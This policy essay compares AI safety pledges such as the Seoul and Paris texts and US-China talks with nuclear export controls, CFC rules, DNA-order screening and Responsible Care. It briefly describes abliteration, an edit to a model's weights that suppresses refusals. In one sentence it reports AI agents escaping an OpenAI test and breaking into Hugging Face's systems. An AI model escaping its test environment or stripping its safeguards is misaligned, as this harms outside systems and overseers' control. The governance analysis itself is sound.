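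Lucas notes in *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group* that by May all five recognised nuclear powers were members of the group. China's membership did not end the disagreement over Pakistan. Hibbs (2011) reported in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* that China was planning two more reactors there, although it had agreed when it joined not to export any more. According to World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship*, the two countries presented the new reactors as part of a 1985 deal.

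The group has no inspectors, no secretariat and no binding rules. Each government decides on export licences under its national law, according to the group's own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The group's leverage comes from the 1992 condition. A country without nuclear weapons that refuses full inspection by the IAEA loses access to nearly all new nuclear imports from 48 governments.

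Growth also made it harder for members to reach the consensus they need for decisions. Hibbs said at a 2011 event that this had become increasingly difficult as the group grew to 46, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary (2011). India is the hardest case. Members have refused to admit it or Pakistan because neither has joined the NPT, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). But in 2008 they let India buy nuclear technology for its inspected civilian plants in return for promises that included a continued moratorium on testing. This secured some restraint from a supplier the group could not admit, while giving India most of the benefit of membership.

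### CFCs

In the 1980s a few chemical companies, led by DuPont, made most of the world's CFCs, which were used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. The *Montreal Protocol* (1987) required governments to cut production and consumption. Negotiators expected new producers to appear. China and India used little CFC per person, but each had more people than all the rich countries using the most, and could make the chemicals itself. If their citizens bought refrigerators that ran on CFCs, the increase could cancel much of the reduction elsewhere.

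The treaty's first inducement to join was a set of trade restrictions. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later to stop importing certain products that contained them. They also had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries. A country outside the treaty could avoid these bans only by showing that it met the same limits.

Each new member made these bans more costly for the countries still outside. If a country's refrigerator makers sold 30 per cent of their exports to member countries, staying out would lose them those sales, and the loss would rise to 90 per cent if enough of their other customers joined. The Seoul commitments have the opposite effect, since every signatory that withholds a dangerous model leaves more customers to the developers that have not signed.

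The second inducement allowed developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year to put off their cuts by ten years. China and India still refused to join. Both could supply their own large markets, so trade bans were a weak threat, and both wanted money and technology to switch to other chemicals.

In London in 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to help developing countries switch to substitutes. The preamble of their amendment, UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, acknowledges that these countries need special provision. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change* describes a new article that requires richer parties to transfer the best available substitutes on "fair and most favorable" terms. The parties also created the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of converting factories. They set its first three-year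 budget at $160 million and promised another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The timing suggests that the money was decisive, though the amount was modest. Companies such as DuPont could sell other coolants that did the same job, so the fund did not have to pay anyone to go without refrigerators. Every member state of the United Nations has since joined the treaty.

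Some production continued illegally. Rich countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996, but developing countries could continue until 2010, so smugglers had a cheap source. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, even though countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists used air measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Governments could therefore detect cheating without cooperation from the factory or even the country it was in.

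### DNA orders

The closest match to the Seoul commitments is a scheme among companies that make DNA to order. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to screen customers and the sequences they order. According to GEN, a biotechnology magazine, the five made 80 per cent of all synthesised genes.

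New companies kept entering the market, and the consortium had 23 members by 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Before joining, a company has to show that it can screen, which is more than any government asked of the signatories at Seoul. However, nobody is required to test it again.

A high market share gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose IGSC's members still make 80 per cent of all genes and catch every dangerous order. A buyer who chose a supplier at random, in proportion to sales, would be screened four times out of five, but someone who wants smallpox DNA can look up the members and order elsewhere. The founders' announcement, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, invited "any company with significant business in gene synthesis" to join, though even a company with very little business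 could fill a dangerous order.

Companies outside the consortium also have a commercial reason to stay out, since screening costs money and delays orders. Two efforts have tried to change this. The Technical Consortium for DNA Synthesis Screening (2022), which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme and the World Economic Forum convened, set out to provide affordable screening software so that small companies would not have to develop their own. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, researchers with federal life-science grants would have had to buy only from suppliers that screened. This would have reserved a large group of customers for companies that followed the rules, including non-members, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

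Benchtop synthesisers are a harder problem because they let a laboratory make its own DNA without an outside company seeing the order. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) notes that the US health department extended its screening recommendations to the machines' manufacturers in 2023. A manufacturer can build screening into the machine, just as an AI developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the owner of either can try to get round the safeguard in private. The manufacturer can at least check each buyer because it supplies every machine, while the developer of an open-weight model can't check everyone who obtains a copy.

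### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had many members and no penalties. The Chemical Manufacturers Association began it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent in a decade. The association required its members to take part. The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, such as continuing to reduce waste, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress.

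*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme's members became cleaner than other chemical companies. It used emissions reports that American factories must file by law, covering 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how small a spill triggers emergency action, because adding up the pounds alone would have been misleading. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then calculated each factory's expected emissions from its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that figure. A company's score was the average for its factories, weighted by size.

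Companies that were dirtier, larger or better known were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members by this measure. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis that allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that method relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the programme made members worse, but they are more confident that it did not make them improve faster than non-members.

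Some of the apparent difference may come from reporting. If members counted their emissions more carefully, they would have looked dirtier than they were. The whole industry also cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Its improvement sped up after 1990, almost entirely because of non-members. King and Lenox suggest one possible explanation, that the programme drew public attention to companies outside it. If so, a list of signatories may do some good by drawing attention to companies that haven't signed, even while shielding signatories from scrutiny.

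The association had not expelled any members for breaking the codes. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body that American nuclear plants run for themselves. The institute had fewer members, who competed less, and it had the backing of a government regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and one of those cases ended with an order to shut down. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need informed outsiders to impose penalties.

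The programme continued to spread, and by 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. By 2002 the American association had a new management system and a security programme with mandatory third-party checks, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the study had helped to bring about improvements. The Seoul commitments resemble the programme as it was in the 1990s, because they also leave companies to set their own limits and assess themselves.

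### Which of these conditions does AI have?

The table compares the four cases with frontier AI on the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| Condition | Nuclear exports | CFCs | DNA orders | Responsible Care, 1990s | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders lose something valuable | Nuclear imports | Trade with members | Very little | Membership of the trade association | Very little |
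| Help with costs | Technology and ready-made lists for China | Multilateral Fund | Shared software | Advice from other members | Some shared tests |
| Independent checks | IAEA inspections of buyers | Air measurements | On entry only | None required | Some government tests |
| Product can be tracked | Yes, apart from some parts and designs | Yes | Orders, but not DNA made on benchtop machines | Emissions, by law | Chips, but not weights |

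Four cases cannot prove which condition was essential, particularly as the two successful groups also had governments rather than companies as members. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, its commitments applied to every Chinese exporter, including companies founded later. The consortium and the chemical association had to recruit companies one at a time, as the hosts at Seoul did.

Access to advanced chips is one benefit in AI that outsiders do want, and it resembles the nuclear technology that the United States offered China in the 1990s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that chips, like nuclear material, have both civilian and military uses, are expensive and countable, and come from a concentrated supply chain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) bases a proposed chip treaty on this comparison.

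A benefit attracts newcomers only if they can earn it. In 1995 the United States told China which steps would open nuclear trade. US chip controls, however, are meant to slow a rival, and no safety promise by DeepSeek or Moonshot would lift them. The EU's AI Act is closer to the Montreal Protocol, because developers must follow it to sell in the EU, though an open-weight developer can give up that market and its model can still spread.

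Helping AI developers pay for safety measures would probably achieve less than similar help did for CFCs. Testing a model is cheap compared with training one, and shared tests could make it cheaper. The larger cost is the income a developer loses when it withholds a model or its weights. The Multilateral Fund could pay a factory to make a different coolant for the same customers, but Z.ai has no comparable substitute to offer the American customers it hopes to reach by publishing its weights.

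Verification is possible but can be hard to agree on. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of security agreements, contrasts the IAEA's inspection powers with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system and has suffered from cheating. The United States rejected a proposed system for the convention partly because inspectors might have learned companies' secrets. AI developers have the same worry about their weights and training methods. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that, where formal verification is out of reach, scholars look to openness, confidence-building measures and contacts between experts. These help when the parties mostly want to comply, but Responsible Care's many meetings between experts did not ensure compliance.

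### What copying changes

The comparison is weakest for model weights. A supplier has to build every reactor it sells, and refrigerator makers need new CFCs every year, so governments get another chance to apply a rule with each sale. A developer has to publish a model's weights only once, and then anyone can copy them at almost no cost. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk.

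This also removes some of the incentives that worked before. The nuclear suppliers let China finish its existing contracts, which covered a known number of reactors in one country. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten more years to comply, during which they produced a limited amount of CFCs. If an AI agreement let a newcomer publish one more model before the rules applied, anyone in the world could keep a copy permanently. Newer developers are only months behind the leaders, so a ten-year grace period would exempt many generations of models.

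Nuclear technology does include designs that can be copied. In 1974 A. Q. Khan, who later ran Pakistan's centrifuge programme, gave his country designs from the European company URENCO, and no supplier could take them back. Pakistan still needed inverters and other parts, which governments could have made harder to get if they had agreed in time. The suppliers agreed on common controls for such parts in 1992, but Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

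Model weights are like the designs, and chips are like the parts. Controlling chips can limit who trains a strong model and who runs one at large scale, but it does much less to prevent a small attack, which needs little computing power.

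## How could safety norms reach many developers?

Agreements between governments could reach the most developers, because a government can impose a rule on every company in its territory, including those not yet founded. The United States and China discussed AI risks several times in 2026 but have announced nothing that binds their developers. Norms could also spread through more signatures, through countries recognising each other's rules, or through duties on the companies that supply chips, computing power and downloads. Some dangerous abilities will spread regardless of any agreement, so societies also need to prepare for them.

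The Seoul list rests on the assumption that the developers that matter are few, can be identified, can be brought to agree, and keep control of their models. The table shows how each approach relates to that assumption.

| Approach | How it helps | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| More signatures | Brings more developers to agree | Finding new developers; control of published weights |
| Mutual recognition | Developers need only follow their own country's rules | Control of published weights |
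| Agreements between governments | Few parties have to agree, and each can find its own developers | Control of published weights, unless the rules apply before release |
| Duties on suppliers | Suppliers are few and know their customers | Developers with their own chips; copies outside the suppliers' systems |
| Preparing society | Works even if all four parts of the assumption fail | Harms that are hard to defend against |

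### More signatures

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November 2026, in Paris and by video. The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It names the Seoul commitments among the efforts it builds on, and makes three commitments of its own, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026):

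1. Policymakers, researchers and developers will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and set up a public repository, which could hold test methods and results.
2. Everyone involved is accountable according to their role. Developers will disclose what their models can do and the known risks, and support independent testing where it is appropriate and proportionate. They will also build ways to shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use.
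3. The signatories will share information about serious incidents and set up early warnings. Governments will give whistleblowers a confidential channel.

The text sets no risk limits or deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth. Unlike the Seoul text, it contains no promise to hold back a model, which makes it weaker in one important way. But the signatories commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so their duties could become stricter as governments write such standards.

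Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call discusses open-weight models. In it, developers "acknowledge the risk posed by the removal or circumvention of safeguards, including abliteration". Abliteration edits a model's weights to suppress the internal pattern that leads it to refuse requests. The clause adds that dealing with this risk should preserve the benefits of open weights, but it sets out no steps for developers to take before they publish a model. The shutdown duty doesn't cover downloaded copies, because it applies only to operations within the developer's control.

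The latest official list, from the Dutch government on 10 November, has nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies. Five of the companies, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had already signed at Seoul. The other four are Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

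The list of signatories was still changing that week. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day earlier, lists six countries and ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI, and invites new endorsements. On 11 November, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Japan's prime minister had not signed.

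Neither list includes Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Of the eleven developers that have come within about a year of the frontier, seven signed the Seoul commitments, but only Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Call. So the Paris Call, the newer text, covers fewer of the developers that matter most, although it adds other kinds of companies.

A summit in New Delhi in February 2026 had drawn more of the large companies by asking for something easier. The signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and four Indian developers, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), which names no Chinese company. The signatories promised to publish, by the next summit, anonymised data on how people use their models, and to test models better in more languages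 and cultural settings.

These pledges may improve models for people who don't speak English, but they don't address severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people discussed national security and loss of control urgently in the corridors, but that neither subject reached the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's separate declaration, a non-binding text for governments, was supported by 88 countries and organisations, including the United States and China. The Paris Call, which asks for more, has the support of nine countries.

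Summit hosts have little to offer a developer that hesitates to sign. The UK can offer prestige and AISI's testing expertise, and South Korea can offer publicity and contacts with its own technology companies. France is part of a large market, but it can't exempt a company that signs from the EU law on who may sell there. None of the three can lift American chip controls or stop competitors from taking customers from a developer that withholds a model.

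A credible test is probably the most useful thing a host could offer. Z.ai has trouble selling paid access to American customers because they distrust Chinese servers. A favourable public report from AISI might help a Chinese developer win customers elsewhere, though it wouldn't remove that distrust. AISI could offer the test only to companies that publish a safety framework, which would give developers a commercial reason to publish one.

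The main objection to collecting signatures is that companies can sign and then do nothing. By METR's count, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories still had no full safety framework in late 2025. A host could answer this by listing a company only once it has published one, much as the DNA companies' consortium checks that a firm can screen orders before letting it join. That rule would make a signature mean more, but it would have cut the Seoul list to 12 names and removed all three Chinese companies.

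### National rules that recognise each other

Under mutual recognition, countries keep their own rules but accept some of the evidence companies produce under each other's rules. The European Union and the United States agreed in 2017 to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, so that a factory would not need two inspections for the same purpose. In AI, a Chinese developer could have its model tested in Beijing, and the EU's AI Office could accept the result as part of the developer's evidence under the AI Act.

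This would suit Chinese developers better than a foreign list, since China tends to adopt a domestic version of an idea before it joins an international one. A company would deal mainly with a regulator it already has to satisfy. The system would cover new companies once their own country's rules applied to them, with no invitation needed.

Before two regulators could recognise each other's test results, they would have to work out which parts of their rules deal with the same danger. Their laboratories would then test the same model for that danger and compare the results. If the results agreed, each regulator could begin to accept the other's results for that test, while still deciding for itself how much risk is acceptable.

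Parts of this already exist among friendly countries. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published their assessment. The Paris Call proposes that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government testing bodies, make results more comparable between countries. China was not a founding member of the network.

On the Chinese side, the obvious starting point is the AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0. Version 2.0 already addressed the risk of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, as Western frameworks do. A foreign regulator could compare the framework with its own rules, but the framework is guidance, and following it doesn't by itself produce a test result or certificate that another country could accept. The AIIA commitments have the same drawback, since they don't clearly require companies to publish test results.

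CAICT's safety benchmark may be more useful, because it does produce results and now covers severe risks such as loss of control. CAICT seldom publicly names the companies whose models it tests, but it could give the names to a foreign regulator in confidence.

Cyberattack skills would be the easiest place to start sharing tests. Shanghai's draft standard requires developers to evaluate these skills, and the EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks. British and American institutes have published several results on Chinese models. Tests for help with biological weapons would be harder to share, because the questions themselves may be dangerous.

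Mutual recognition could let developers choose the most lenient regulator. If China ran an easy test and the EU had to accept the results, the agreement would weaken European rules without strengthening Chinese ones. Recognising one test at a time reduces this danger, especially if each side also repeats some of the other's tests. If a regulator rechecked one in five models at random, a developer with wrong test results for four models would have a 41 per cent chance (0.8^4) that none of them would be rechecked, so one in five might be too few.

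Open weights make it easier for a foreign laboratory to recheck a test, but a recheck after release can only expose a bad test and make regulators trust the next test less. To prevent a dangerous release, the laboratory would need the model before release, and Chinese developers may be as reluctant to hand over unreleased weights as American developers would be.

### Agreements between governments

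The United States and China held their first AI risk talks of 2026 in May. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for it. The dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

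Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the next meeting to go somewhat further. He said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers armed forces and places no duty on Moonshot or OpenAI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on guardrails, but other accounts do not confirm it.

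An agreement that did bind companies would have unusually wide reach. All eleven developers near the frontier are American or Chinese, so the two countries' governments could cover them all. That includes Moonshot and Xiaomi, which had signed neither the Seoul nor the Chinese pledge by mid-2025. The rules would also apply to any little-known company in either country that emerged as DeepSeek did. They would miss developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, whose models are further behind.

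An agreement between two governments is also easier to maintain than one among eleven companies. If each party has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all do is 90 per cent with two parties and 57 per cent with eleven. However, this helps only if the governments can enforce the rules. If each company still had a 5 per cent chance of breaking them unnoticed, the chance that all eleven complied would again be 57 per cent.

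The American and Chinese governments have already shown that they can intervene, so neither would have to start from nothing if it wanted to require a test before release. American officials temporarily restricted Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. Since October, Chinese companies have had to register before exporting listed AI technology, so Beijing knows who is about to publish a model.

The incident channel would be of limited use unless developers first reported incidents to their own governments. For example, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Before the US government could warn China's about a similar incident, OpenAI would have to notice it, decide that it was serious and tell an official who knew about the channel. California's law requires developers of very large models to report such incidents, but to the state rather than the federal government,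 and it probably doesn't cover most newer developers. The channel could therefore reach more companies only if both countries broadened their domestic reporting requirements.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not say who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, each side may also stay silent about its own failures, particularly if a report could lead to new sanctions. A narrow list of reportable incidents would be easier to follow, and could start with cases in which a model attacks outside systems without instructions or someone steals a frontier model's weights.

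China has also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would be open to other countries and based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in July 2025. The organization's members would be states, so each could in principle bring in all of its developers. It would cover five of the eleven developers near the frontier if China joined without the United States, and all eleven if both joined. Countries that summit hosts seldom invite could also bring in smaller developers, which matters more as training gets cheaper.

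American membership looks unlikely. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) said in March that Washington might support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Britain hopes to take international standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, so countries could discuss standards with both there without first creating an organisation.

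The United States and China don't need to stop competing to agree on a narrow safety rule, though one objection is that rivals will not restrain their own companies. Bessent argued that American developers needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and the US government tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But both countries have an interest in keeping powerful cyberattack tools away from criminals, who could use them against either country. A rule that both governments test models for cyberattack ability before release might delay a developer by a few weeks, but it would not decide which country leads in AI.

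Time is a greater difficulty, because governments could finish an agreement about today's abilities long after those abilities had become common. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group nine years after the first American offer, while cyberattack abilities have spread from the leading models to open-weight ones in four to seven months.

### Duties on chip makers, cloud providers and model hosts

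Governments can also reach developers, even those that have not signed any safety agreement, through the companies that sell them chips or rent them computing power. A chip maker knows which firms place large orders, and a cloud provider knows who rents thousands of chips and for how long. A law could require these suppliers to verify customers' identities, report unusually large purchases or rentals, and refuse customers who do not meet a safety requirement.

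The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that others could use for cyberattacks. The restrictions of November 2026 instead limit the advanced chips available to Chinese companies, including chips in overseas data centres that those companies rent, AsiaOne reports. Cloud providers may have to find out more about their customers as a result, but the restrictions are meant to deny computing power to a rival country, whatever the customer does about safety.

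If chip providers had to report large rentals, the reporting threshold would determine which developers authorities learned about. Suppose providers had to report anyone who rented at least 1,000 advanced chips for a month. A company that rented a cluster like the one DeepSeek used for V3, with 2,048 chips for nearly two months, would appear in the reports. MiniMax's reinforcement learning for M1 would not, because it used 512 chips for three weeks. A threshold of 500 chips for two weeks would cover both, but also many businesses that use chips only to run models for their customers. Authorities would then have to ask each business how it was using the chips.

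A company could divide its work between several cloud providers to stay below the limit. Splitting a single large training run this way makes it slower and harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but producing training examples or running many small experiments is much easier to split. A developer that owns its chips would appear only in the chip maker's records. Duties on cloud providers and chip makers therefore work better together than separately.

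They also need cooperation from China. Bessent said that Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they may still buy with a licence, as they try to develop their own. He thought the Chinese chips were probably many years behind. The more these companies succeed, the less anyone will be able to learn from NVIDIA's records. But most developers in China also depend on a limited number of domestic chip makers and cloud companies, so Beijing could impose similar duties on those suppliers.

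Duties on cloud providers can also restore some of the control that a developer gives up when it releases its weights. Many customers will pay a provider to run Kimi K3 for them because the hardware is expensive. The provider receives their requests, so it can filter and log them as the developer of a closed model would. If a customer instead rents bare chips and loads the model privately, the provider could still check the customer's identity, but it wouldn't normally see the requests.

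A model host such as Hugging Face could ask developers to show test results beside a download, delay the most capable new models until someone has tested them, or remove versions that have been deliberately stripped of their safeguards. The site has far too many models for staff to examine each one by hand, but they could concentrate on original models and on copies advertised as having their safeguards removed.

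By signing the Paris Call, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, accepted that everyone involved has responsibilities suited to their role. The text lists duties for policymakers and developers of frontier models, but none for hosts. Adding some would be a small step, since a host has already signed.

Developers who dislike a host's rules can release their models elsewhere. Mistral released models in 2023 through BitTorrent, which lets users download files from one another without a central website. At 100 megabits a second, even Kimi K3 would download in about two and a half days if it occupies 2.8 terabytes. Hosts therefore can't stop a model from spreading, and determined attackers will still get the weights. But hosts can reduce casual misuse and tell ordinary users which versions are safer, which is worth doing.

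Pressure on suppliers could also give a handful of companies power over everyone who builds AI. A cloud provider that also trains models might report or refuse its competitors too readily. Governments could limit this by setting the criteria themselves, requiring that reports go to a regulator under confidentiality rules, and letting customers appeal. They would also have to protect small research groups, whose need for cheap computing and open models is one of the main arguments for openness.

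### Preparing for abilities that will spread

Preparation means planning for a likely future in which many people have an AI capability that only the leading developers have now. It involves testing the leading models for that capability, estimating when open-weight models will catch up, and using the time until then to reduce the harm the capability could do. No developer has to agree to anything, although the tests are better if the leading developers cooperate.

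The clearest case so far is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which defenders could use for more than four months before the weights of GLM-5.3 became public. If defenders fixed a flaw in that time and users installed the fix, attackers could not use GLM-5.3 to exploit it.

This head start helps most with flaws that exist when an ability first appears. New flaws keep turning up, and each fix can show attackers where the problem was, as happened with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. Suppose a software company publishes a fix on Monday, an attacker with an open model needs two days to build an attack from it, and a hospital installs updates after two weeks. The hospital is exposed for twelve days. If the model's weights had come out six months later, the hospital would be safer from this flaw, but a similar fix published after the release would still leave it exposed for twelve days. Only faster updates, or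 systems that limit the damage before an update arrives, can reduce that risk.

Defending against biological weapons requires different preparation, because an attacker still has to obtain materials and carry out laboratory work. Screening DNA orders can stop an attacker who got help from any model, whether it came from OpenAI, Z.ai or an unknown developer. Making screening compulsory, for benchtop DNA synthesizers as well as for orders, would therefore protect against misuse of many developers' models.

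Preparation also depends on warnings, which could come through the Paris Call's third commitment and the US-China channel. Warnings help only if the people who receive them can act on them, so a government that learns of a new AI ability should tell software companies, hospitals and DNA suppliers as well as its intelligence services.

Some people worry that talk of preparation gives developers an excuse to release dangerous models. Preparation may also fail. Ransomware gangs may adapt faster than hospitals, as Papadatos argued, and a new pathogen could spread before anyone had a vaccine. These are good reasons to slow the spread of the most dangerous abilities, particularly in biology, but they do less to justify neglecting preparation, because the abilities already in open-weight models will remain available.

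Paying for updates is a harder problem. A hospital pays most of the cost of updating its systems to defend against a new model, while the developer that published the model pays none. Governments could pay for updates in essential services, or require leading developers to give defenders free access to new models before general release. Anthropic has voluntarily provided similar access, but a commercial company can stop when the cost rises.

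### Which approaches work together

Suppose a new Chinese company rents 3,000 chips to train a model and plans to publish the weights. Its cloud provider reports the rental to the authorities, so they learn about the company months before they would have seen it on a leaderboard. They require the company to test the model for cyberattack skills, using a method that American laboratories have checked. The model does well enough to be dangerous, so the authorities warn Washington through the incident channel, and the company gives defenders in both countries access for two months before it uploads the weights. The site that hosts the model posts the test results beside the download.

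Parts of this already exist. Chinese developers register before they export listed technology, CAICT has suitable tests, Z.ai has staged a release that gave defenders two weeks to prepare, and the two governments have agreed on a channel. But China still has no binding rule that makes developers test for severe risks before release, and the two countries have not agreed on what level of ability would trigger a warning or how long defenders should have to prepare.

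Voluntary pledges can help lawmakers write the missing rules. China's regulations on algorithms and deepfakes grew out of an industry pledge, and California now requires large developers to follow frameworks like those some of them first published voluntarily. A pledge is most useful here if companies commit to trying a specific measure, such as a test or a waiting period, so that legislators can later see how burdensome it was and whether it worked.

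American chip policy is harder to use for spreading safety norms. The US government could offer Chinese developers more rented computing power if they tested their models before release, which would give them a stronger reason to cooperate than any summit host can offer. But this would give up part of the lead that the chip controls are meant to protect. As long as the controls serve only to slow China down, Chinese developers gain nothing from the US government by being careful.
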